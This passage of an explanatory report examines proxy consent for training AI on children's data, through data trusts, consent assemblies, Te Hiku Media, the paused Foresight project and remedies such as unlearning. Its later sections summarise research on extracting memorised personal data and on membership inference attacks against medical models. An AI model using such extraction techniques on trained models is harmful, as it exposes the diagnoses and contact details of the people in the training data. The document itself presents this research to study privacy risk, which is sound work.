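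Members who disliked a decision could leave and join another trust. This is harder when several people share the data, so each trust would need its own rules for separating it. The trustees would also have to check that members had the right to contribute the data they brought. For example, a father who had secretly recorded a playgroup could not put the other children's voices into a trust.

The authors expect few people to join a trust without encouragement. One remedy they consider is to assign everyone to a publicly funded default trust that people could easily leave, much as some countries enrol workers in pensions. They warn that this is paternalistic. For children, it would also treat a parent's silence as agreement, unless the trustees could only refuse requests.

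### Cooperatives, intermediaries and data altruism

People use "data trust" for several arrangements, as ODI's *What are bottom-up data institutions and how do they empower people?* acknowledges. In a data cooperative, the members own the organisation and vote on how to run it. Trustees must use their own judgment on behalf of the beneficiaries, even when most beneficiaries want something else. Delacroix and Lawrence point out that a trust whose terms required constant consultation would work much like a cooperative, but with stricter duties on the people in charge.

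The European Union's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, regulates data intermediaries, services that connect people or companies who have data with others who want it. An intermediary must notify a national authority, may not exploit the data for its own purposes, and must act in the best interests of any individuals it serves. A data cooperative, which the act treats as one type of intermediary, may negotiate terms for its members. However, according to the act's preamble, people cannot waive their GDPR rights, so each member still has to consent personally.

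A data altruism organisation is a registered non-profit that collects data people donate for purposes of general interest, such as medical research. A mother could donate a recording of her baby's cough to one, but a company building a voice assistant for profit could not register as one. Few organisations have registered. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would move these rules into the Data Act and make registration voluntary for intermediaries.

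A data altruism organisation or an intermediary can make it easier to give or refuse consent, but the act does not let either consent on someone's behalf. A parent would still have to consent for a baby.

### What the pilots did

The ODI ran three pilots between December 2018 and March 2019 with money from the UK government. It defined a data trust as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data". One pilot looked at sharing data to tackle the illegal trade in wild animals. The ODI says another, on food waste in supply chains, concerned data that businesses share with each other, and the third, in the London borough of Greenwich, covered parking spaces and the heating system of a council-owned housing block.

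The Greenwich tenants most resembled Delacroix and Lawrence's members, since heating data can show when somebody is at home. But that pilot was a feasibility study, and nobody pooled any rights. All three pilots ended after about four months. The ODI reported "huge demand" for data trusts and called for more funding, and the wildlife team was seeking money to carry out its plan.

The Data Trusts Initiative, which Lawrence and Delacroix helped to lead, then tried the bottom-up version. In March 2022 it announced pilots in Brixham, a fishing town in Devon, and in Scotland, according to the University of Cambridge (2022). The Scottish pilot is close to a data trust for children because it involves Born in Scotland, a study of pregnant women and their babies. Parents and carers consent to the use of their own data and their child's, and the University of Warwick suggested that expert trustees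 could decide on uses nobody had anticipated. A biobank's access committee already does something similar, but trustees would also owe a legal duty to the child.

As of early December 2026, none of the three pilots appears to have become a working trust that decides who may use its members' data. Born in Scotland invited up to 15 participants to watch a three-minute video about data trusts and give their views on the idea (*Participant Information Sheet*, 2025). The project's funding ran from 2021 to 2025 (Bell, *Data Trusts for Health Research*, 2025). The third pilot concerned the records of general practitioners (GPs), England's family doctors. In *Unlocking the promise of UK health data* (2025), Redhead, Bowden and colleagues were still considering the case for a charitable trust to hold those records.

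GPAI's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*, an international review of existing projects, found that most performed four or five of the six functions the reviewers expected of a data trust. Many had built a safe place to pool data. The clear gap was in the role of trustees. A short grant can pay for a secure system, but trustees need a steady income, insurance and a developer with some reason to negotiate. Developers who can scrape data or get it from a platform seldom have such a reason.

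Most existing schemes are closer to cooperatives. MIDATA, a Swiss non-profit founded in 2015, stores copies of people's health data and lets them decide study by study whether to share it. This suits adults who want to manage their own data, but it provides no one to decide for those who can't.

### Consent assemblies

In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose leaving the decision to an assembly chosen by lot, like the citizens' assemblies that debated abortion and same-sex marriage in Ireland. A regulator or a company would request a decision on one purpose for the data, such as training image generators. The organisers might write to between 10,000 and 30,000 people, then draw between 30 and 200 members from the volunteers. They would balance the assembly by age, sex, income and attitudes to privacy so that it resembled the population.

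The assembly's members would question the company, lawyers and independent experts, discuss the request with a neutral facilitator, and accept it, reject it or set conditions. Kyi and colleagues suggest that the assembly issue only recommendations that at least 75% of members support. Individuals could still opt out, and a new assembly would meet when the technology or the law changed.

In their generative AI example, a start-up offers several platforms money for pictures their users have uploaded. Some users have deleted their accounts, and many pictures show people who never had an account. The data protection authority surveys several thousand people and invites both users and non-users to an assembly. It also holds a separate assembly for women and racialised people, because AI systems have harmed both groups before. The main assembly rejects the start-up's request because nobody who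 uploaded a picture could have foreseen this use.

That result is hypothetical. Kyi and colleagues developed the design in their own discussions and had one outside expert review the scenarios, but no real assembly has tested it. They cite encouraging evidence from ordinary citizens' assemblies, including one study in which 75% of proposed policies won more than 90% agreement. But those assemblies advised on public policy, and a parliament could reject their advice, whereas an assembly on AI training would decide what happens to other people's photographs.

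An assembly may be too divided to make a recommendation. If 60% of members oppose the training, for example, the assembly falls short of the 75% it needs, and whether the start-up gets the pictures depends on a default rule written by somebody else. A rule that the start-up may not proceed unless 75% of members support the training would better protect the people in the pictures.

Selection by lot can also miss small groups. If 1% of the population has a child with a visible disability, the chance that a random assembly of 100 includes none of those parents is

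0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Kyi and colleagues would therefore stratify the lottery and hold separate assemblies for groups with particular concerns, including children. That makes the process fairer but slower and more expensive.

An assembly also could not give consent under the GDPR, because each person must consent individually. Kyi and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that assemblies could recommend defaults that individuals then accept or change. A default of refusal would fit the law easily, but a default of consent would count silence as agreement. An assembly would be more useful for adding limits on training that a company justifies by its legitimate interests, since nobody asks the bystanders in that case.

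### Te Hiku Media and Māori speech

Many Indigenous peoples regard some knowledge as belonging to the group. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). They give a people a claim over data about them even when no individual is identifiable, whereas under most privacy law de-identification ends the claim.

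Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, applied this idea to AI. In 2018 it asked people to read Māori phrases aloud on a website, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recogniser. It also looks after an archive of interviews with Māori elders, many of whom have died.

Te Hiku regards itself as the *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of the recordings and does not claim to own them. Its licence allows others to use the data only if they respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers agreed to and return the benefits to Māori. Te Hiku refused access to Lionbridge, an American company that supplied speech data to technology firms.

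The arrangement has lasted longer than most of the pilots, probably because Te Hiku was an existing institution with a community that already trusted it. Local tribes own the broadcaster, speakers know who is responsible, and everybody can see a benefit in tools that keep the language in use. The recordings were also scarce, so refusing to hand them over deprived outsiders of something they could not easily get elsewhere.

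But Te Hiku can refuse only developers who ask. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recogniser it released in 2022, on web audio that included Māori, and Te Hiku's staff objected that it had not asked Māori people first. The licence also doesn't settle who speaks for a Māori family in Auckland that disagrees with the broadcaster. The family could give recordings of their own voices to another developer, but not their grandmother's interview from the archive. Her descendants and the wider community both have a claim to that interview, and as its guardian, Te Hiku has reason to consult the family before deciding.

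### Foresight and England's family doctors

Foresight is a generative AI model that predicts patients' future health from their medical histories. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people, inside a secure system run by NHS England, the body in charge of the health service. Because 57 million is roughly the population of England, the records must have included those of millions of children and many adults who lacked capacity.

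GPs had supplied some of the data for research on Covid-19. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* reports that a joint committee of the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said nobody had told it about the AI training. In May 2025 the committee wrote to NHS England to question whether the project was lawful (Patient Safety Learning, *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*). The RCGP (2025) confirmed that the committee asked for a pause and wanted NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's privacy regulator.

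NHS England told the GP magazine Pulse that it would pause the Foresight project while its data protection officer carried out a review. It does not appear to have published the result, and its undated *Foresight AI case study* page still describes the research as "currently paused". *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), by the campaign group medConfidential, argues that the project claimed success although its own preprint contained no evidence of it.

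The doctors were in a good position to object. Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that each practice is the legal controller of its patients' records, so GPs had a duty to ask questions and the expertise to know which ones to ask. Fifty-seven million patients could hardly have done this themselves. A pause also left options open for everyone, including patients who wanted the research to continue.

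That does not mean the committee could have consented for them. Patients did not elect it, and its members have no duty to put patients' interests before the profession's. The BMA's dispute with the government in 2026 shows why that matters. Almost 17,000 GPs voted to reject a new contract, but the government imposed it anyway. The BMA then urged practices to stop honouring voluntary agreements to share data for purposes other than care, hoping to show the government how much it relied on patient data held by GPs. The BMA's *GPs in England say progress made but government offer is insufficient* also cites concerns about the American software company Palantir and data breaches at organisations such as UK Biobank, so the motives were mixed. But a trustee could not use the beneficiaries' data as leverage in its own pay dispute.

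GPs may soon have less power to object to how patient records are used. According to minutes reported by Pulse, it "would not be appropriate" for GPs to control the single patient record that the NHS is planning. The BMA's GP committee disagrees. If the government takes control of the records away from GPs, it should give an independent body the power to refuse uses that patients were never told about.

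### A trust for school recordings

Suppose a developer wants recordings of nine-year-olds reading aloud to train a reading tutor, and parents in an English town set up a trust to handle the request. Each year 500 families join. Involve (2019), a charity that studied decision-making for the ODI's pilots, found that each trust needs its own rules, but most must first settle their purpose, then whose data they will share and on what terms. This trust's written terms might allow only reading tools for children and forbid imitating a child's voice. Each new model would need the trustees' approval. The trust could accept only recordings of one child reading alone, so that it wouldn't need every family in a class to agree.

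The developer should not appoint any trustees, and the school should not appoint a majority if it will get the tutor at a discount. Parents could elect some, and an outside body such as a children's charity could choose the rest. Both kinds of trustee are necessary because parents know their children but may be tempted by a payment. The trustees would owe their duty to the children, so they should refuse to sell the recordings for a general voice assistant even if most parents voted for the sale. A cooperative run by the parents would have to accept the vote.

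English trust law helps here because a child can be a beneficiary but cannot agree to change a trust's terms. Unless the terms allow the change, a court would have to approve it on the child's behalf. That process is slow, as it should be when the data's use changes from reading tutors to voice assistants.

The trustees also need funding that does not depend on giving consent. If their income came from a share of the licence fees, they would lose money each time they refused. They could instead charge developers the same fee for each application, whether or not they consent, or rely on a public grant.

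The trustees' decisions would bind only families that joined, and not replying to the invitation would count as not joining. Families that joined would accept the trustees' judgment, but only within the written purpose. The trustees should tell them about each reading tool early enough that a family that disliked it could withdraw its child's recording before training began. If the trustees changed the purpose, every family would have to agree again, and the recordings of those who did not would be left out of training. A vote of 400 to 100 could settle the matter for the 400 children whose parents agreed, but the majority has no parental authority over the other 100.

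The trustees need less justification to refuse than to agree, because a willing parent can still send the developer her own recording of her child. But if the trust held nearly all the recordings of children with a rare speech disorder, a refusal might end the only project that could help those children, so the trustees would need to give families their reasons.

Children should gain control gradually. From about 14, the trustees could ask for a pupil's assent before each new model and treat her refusal as final. Older pupils could also advise the trustees, though they can't yet be trustees. Unlike a hospital that recruited newborns, a school can ask pupils in their last year, when it still knows where they are, whether they want to stay in the trust as adults. Their answers would take effect at 18.

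Some members would have moved away or would not answer. Because they joined at nine, before most children can give meaningful agreement, the trustees should keep their recordings out of new models. The trust could manage without these recordings, since even if every member left at 18, it would still hold those of nine years' intake, or 4,500 children. Members who stayed would be ordinary adult beneficiaries, able to vote for trustees, stand for election and take their own recordings out.

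## What can a person take back after a model has been trained?

A pupil who leaves a data trust at 18 can take her recordings with her, but the developer can keep using a reading tutor it trained on them when she was nine. Most choices parents make for a child are easier to reverse. A girl whose mother signed her up for violin lessons, for example, can stop playing whenever she likes. If nobody can reverse a decision about training, a parent who agrees to it is also deciding for the adult the child will become, so proxy consent is easier to defend when someone can undo it later.

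### Four remedies

Suppose a hospital trained a speech-therapy model on recordings of 100,000 children. One of them is now 18 and wants her data back.

The hospital can delete her stored recordings if it can find them, but de-identification may make that impossible. Deletion takes little effort and stops the hospital from leaking the recordings or using them again. It does not remove copies that other laboratories hold or change the trained model. The Washington preschool form promised little more than deletion.

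A hospital can leave a person's data out of the next model it trains. This takes almost no extra work if the hospital was going to train a replacement anyway. But developers often build a new model from an old one, or train it on the old one's outputs, so the data may still have some influence on the new model. The old model also stays in use until the replacement is ready. If the hospital published the old model's parameters, people who downloaded them can keep using their copies indefinitely.

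Unlearning means changing the current model so that it behaves as if a person's data had never been used to train it. A developer can do this exactly, by retraining without that person's data, or approximately, by adjusting the finished model. Adjusting takes less computation but is much harder to check.

The hospital can also destroy the model. This certainly works for the hospital's own copies, but patients lose a tool they were using, and the contributions of 99,999 other children are wasted.

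If the hospital offers only the first two remedies, her loss depends on how much the current model has kept.

### What language models memorise

A model has memorised a record if it has kept information about that record beyond the general patterns it learned from all the records. The record is extractable if somebody can get the model to reproduce it. Researchers have to distinguish both from correct prediction, because a capable language model can finish many sentences it has never seen.

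Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested how often OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, repeats that data word for word. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 from articles dated after that data ended. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5% of the training passages, but also for about 1.8% of the unseen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent copying could have been guesswork. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Earlier estimates range from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), but these are averages for particular models and methods.

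By the same researchers' measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but someone making 100,000 attempts at each passage could reliably extract only 12.3% of the book word for word. Models memorise text more when it appears many times in their training data, so a bestseller is a poor guide to how much of a family's blog a model will memorise.

Personal details are short, and a single leak can do harm. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) chose 500 documents from the training data of Pythia, a family of open models released in 2023. Each contained a real email address or phone number. Maricato gave the largest model tested the text just before it, sampled 32 continuations, and looked for an exact match. He repeated the test with the wrong preceding text to rule out strings that the model produces everywhere. The model reproduced the right detail, and only in the right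 context, for 83 documents (16.6%). The rate was about 36% in computer code and 12% in ordinary prose, and the smallest model's overall rate was only 5.6%. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) found a similar rate of 13.6% among 483 details that they had checked by hand.

In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested other models in 32 languages and found that most apparent leaks came from clues in the prompt. If the prompt names Jane Smith and her employer, for example, a model can guess her work email. Many of the phone numbers the models "leaked" differed by a digit or two from a fax number in the prompt. Without such clues, the leaks fell almost to zero.

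Maricato's control swaps the preceding text, which also removes Jane Smith's name, so some of his 83 leaks may be guesses based on her name. Phone numbers are harder to guess that way, though, and his figures imply that the model reproduced 19 of 200. Such leaks probably do happen, but less often than 16.6% suggests. An attacker would also need to already have the text that came before the detail.

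### What medical models memorise

Image generators trained on medical scans can memorise far more of their training data than Carlini and colleagues could recover from Stable Diffusion. *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025) estimates that the generators it tested had memorised about 37% of the patient data, and that 69% of the supposedly synthetic scans were copies of real patients' scans. It also reports that larger datasets reduce memorisation and that training for too long increases it. Memorisation is a particular concern for children's scans, because there are so few of them and hospitals may be tempted to publish synthetic scans as a safe substitute.

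Models of hospital records seem less prone to this. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one such model could be made to reveal sensitive diagnoses. Given only demographic details such as age, the model never confidently predicted one. Given the first 50 entries in each patient's record, it flagged 202 patients as having a mental health condition and was right about 72% of them, but it missed nearly nine in ten of the patients who had one. Some predictions of this kind are reasonable medical inferences, such as suggesting HIV for a patient with a very low count of a type of immune cell. Others are more worrying, such as predicting alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose record showed little beyond a history of falls.

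Even if a model never reproduces its training data, it may reveal that a patient's record was included. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has the record runs it through the model and checks whether the model is unusually confident about it. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured how well this works on seven medical datasets. For each dataset, they trained 200 models, each on a random selection of about half the patients, then compared the models trained on a given patient's data with those that were not.

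On average, the attack did little better than guessing. But for a few patients it was almost always right, and with the largest model trained on skin images, it was nearly perfect for one patient in ten. Among the most exposed 1% of patients in a set of emergency department records, those on Medicaid (US health insurance for people on low incomes) appeared more than twice as often as expected, and Black patients 31% more often. The attack shows only that a patient was in the dataset, which may reveal nothing if the hospital trained on everybody but reveals a diagnosis if it trained only on cancer patients. In TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), Knolle imagines a recovered patient who pays a higher insurance premium years later because of an exposed diagnosis and never learns why.

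### When a model remembers its own patient

Memorisation can also harm a patient when nobody attacks the model. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) used the same method of 200 models on heart traces, chest X-rays and emergency records, this time training on each patient's older records and testing on the newer ones. Models that had trained on a patient's old records sometimes leaned toward that patient's old state of health. When patients came back with a condition that their earlier records did not show, these models were more likely to miss it. When nothing had changed, they were more accurate than they should have been.

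The effect was usually small. With one common type of model, it changed the predictions for 2.25% of the later emergency records. A few predictions in the study moved by more than 70 percentage points, and some heart traces showed an effect more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. In a simulation with no doctor checking the results, the researchers found only a modest number of extra missed diagnoses.

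Even a model trained today on a hospital's archive may read a 30-year-old woman's heart trace less accurately because the archive includes a healthy trace taken when she was five. Her parents may have agreed to a study with no physical risk, and neither they nor a review board would have thought to ask about this later risk. If the hospital de-identified the archive, it cannot easily tell which patients' traces doctors should read without the model.

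### Retraining in shards

The surest form of unlearning is to retrain the model without the person's data. Retraining a large model for each request is far too expensive. In 2019 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that requires less retraining. The developer splits the data into parts called shards, trains a small model on each, and combines the models' answers by a vote or an average. To remove one person's data, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

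Suppose the hospital splits its 100,000 recordings, one per child, into 20 shards of 5,000. Removing one child means retraining one model, at about 5% of the full cost. But requests add up. If 10 children at random ask to leave, the expected number of models to retrain is

20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 8

and if 60 ask, it is about 19, which is hardly better than starting again. Accuracy suffers too. On the square-root rule from the cough example, a single model trained on everything would be wrong about 0.3% of the time and each small model about 1.4%. Combining their answers recovers only part of the difference.

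The hospital could reduce the amount of retraining by planning for withdrawals. People whose parents signed for them are probably more likely to reconsider than adults who signed for themselves. A hospital with data from both can put the children's data in a few separate shards and retrain only the parts of the model that used them when a group turns 18. The method suits a model that sorts scans or scores speech, but is a poor fit for a large language model, which gets much of its ability from being trained as one very big model on all the data.

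### Unlearning without retraining

Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead. A developer might train it a little further to give wrong or empty answers about the data it should forget, while also training it on other data to preserve its general ability. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the usual test of success as whether the result behaves like a model retrained without the data.

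Many unlearning methods appear to work at first but fail later. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), researchers made a small Llama model unlearn a set of facts and then retrained it on a few of them. It substantially recovered other facts from the set, which suggests that the unlearning had hidden the facts rather than removed them. In most of the models, forgotten knowledge came back even after harmless further training. *BLUR* (2025) gives the example of models that had unlearned biosecurity material and regained some of it after training on ordinary text. A developer could therefore undo an unlearning request by accident during a routine update.

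Image models have the same weakness. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) restored a model's performance on a forgotten category with a few easily obtained images. In *BLADE* (2026), both the new method and an existing one became less effective when the model was shown the removed data again. That is weaker evidence than the test in *Erase or Hide?*, because any model can learn something it is shown.

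At least one method has done much better. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), researchers retrained an image-and-text model on 20% of the visual data it had forgotten, and its accuracy on that data rose only from 29.3% to 30.6%. The model regained more accuracy when they used more of the data.

These experiments mostly remove a set of facts or a category of image. A speech model may retain very little from one girl's recordings, but it is also harder to prove that the developer has removed it. She would have to take the developer's word for it, or trust an outside tester with access to the model. For now, an offer to "unlearn" a child's data is worth accepting, but it is not a good reason for parents to agree to training.

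### Orders to destroy a model

US regulators have sometimes required companies to destroy models. The FTC accused Everalbum, which made the photo storage app Ever, of turning on face recognition for most users without asking and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Under a settlement finalised in 2021, Everalbum had to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' uploads. MediaPost's *Everalbum Will Delete Facial Recognition Data To Settle FTC Complaint* reports that Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called this "an important course correction" because the agency had previously let violators keep their algorithms.

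The 2022 case against Kurbo, a weight-loss app owned by the former Weight Watchers, applied the same remedy to children's data. Kurbo accepted users as young as eight. The FTC alleged that it had collected their data without proper parental consent and kept it indefinitely, and that hundreds of users who had signed up as teenagers later changed their birthdates to show that they were under 13. The companies paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any models developed "in whole or in part" from the children's data, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Childrens Personal Information* (2022). It was the first COPPA case to use this remedy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. The companies could keep a child's data if a parent had since given the missing consent.

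The FTC has not applied the remedy consistently. It imposed the remedy on Edmodo but did not announce it for Amazon. All these cases ended in settlements, which bind only the companies involved.

In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that regulators can order a company to erase a model it developed by processing personal data unlawfully, if milder measures such as a fine or deleting part of the dataset are not enough. But under the opinion, if the company has made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its later use, and the earlier breach does not make that use unlawful. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that anyone could extract personal data from it, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant. Whether a person still has any rights over a model can therefore depend on evidence like Maricato's.

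None of this helps the 18-year-old whose mother gave valid permission. The orders punish companies that broke the law, but the hospital did nothing wrong, and the daughter disagrees with her mother's decision. Destroying a useful model each time this happened would also be unfair to the other families.

### A decision that outlasts the parent

A parent's authority over a newborn ends after 18 years, but the effects of the parent's decision can last much longer.

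One option is to wait until the person can choose, as Feinberg's view suggests. This works well for the 15-year-old in physiotherapy, who is nearly an adult, but badly for infants. A model that detects infants' chest infections needs recordings of infants' coughs, and today's babies would go without it while the developer waited. The hospital would also have to keep the recordings and an up-to-date address for 18 years, which gives thieves longer to steal them. Most people might then never answer, as happened with the proton registry. For infants' data, waiting mostly means never using it. That is reasonable for a general voice assistant, which can learn from willing adults.

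Another reply is to allow only training that leaves no recoverable trace. The best available tool is differential privacy. During training, the developer caps how far any one person's data can move the parameters and adds random noise to hide what remains. In its simplest form, this guarantees that for any possible result,

chance of that result with her data ≤ e^ε × chance without it

where ε (epsilon) measures how weak the protection is. Suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that a girl was or was not in the data. If ε is 1, nothing he learns from the model can raise his estimate above about 73%. If ε is 10, the guarantee is practically worthless, because the limit is above 99.99%.

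This answers much of the objection about permanence, because the girl has very little to take back if the model is almost the same as it would have been without her. In the study of memorisation bias, Knolle and colleagues found that differential privacy almost eliminated the effect on later records, even at weak settings, but only when they applied it to each patient as a whole. Protecting each record separately left much of the bias, because one patient's records resemble each other. The protected models were less accurate, partly because the researchers kept only one record per patient.

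The noise added for differential privacy tends to hide rare cases first, so children with unusual conditions may benefit least from a model trained this way. Differential privacy also doesn't help people who object to the product itself. A woman whose parents contributed her voice to a surveillance tool may be ashamed of that, however little the tool learned from her.

The remaining option is to allow training that can't be undone when the risk is very low. Parents make permanent choices as part of raising a child, but training usually serves other people, so it should have to meet a stricter limit on risk. The infant's cough recording, with no name attached, probably meets that limit, while a genome used to train a generative model probably does not.

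Developers should judge "very low" by the most exposed child rather than the average one. If the risk is close to zero for most of 100,000 children but an attacker could identify one in 1,000 almost perfectly, that is still 100 children, and parents cannot know whether their child is one of them. The developer can find out by testing the model before release, as Knolle's team recommends. Removing the most exposed children's records may not solve the problem. *Building an Ethical and Trustworthy Biomedical AI Ecosystem* describes an "onion effect", in which removing the most vulnerable records makes others vulnerable. The developer would have to test again after each removal, or use differential privacy for everyone.

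For children, the second reply is the most useful, along with waiting when the product does not need children's data. Before signing, a parent should also know which of the four remedies the developer will provide and for how long.

Waiting does not help a woman with advanced dementia, because she will not regain the capacity to choose. But the objection is weaker in her case, because the main risk is that her son misjudges the views she already held. If he is unsure what she would have wanted, he has a good reason to refuse any training that the developer could not reverse.
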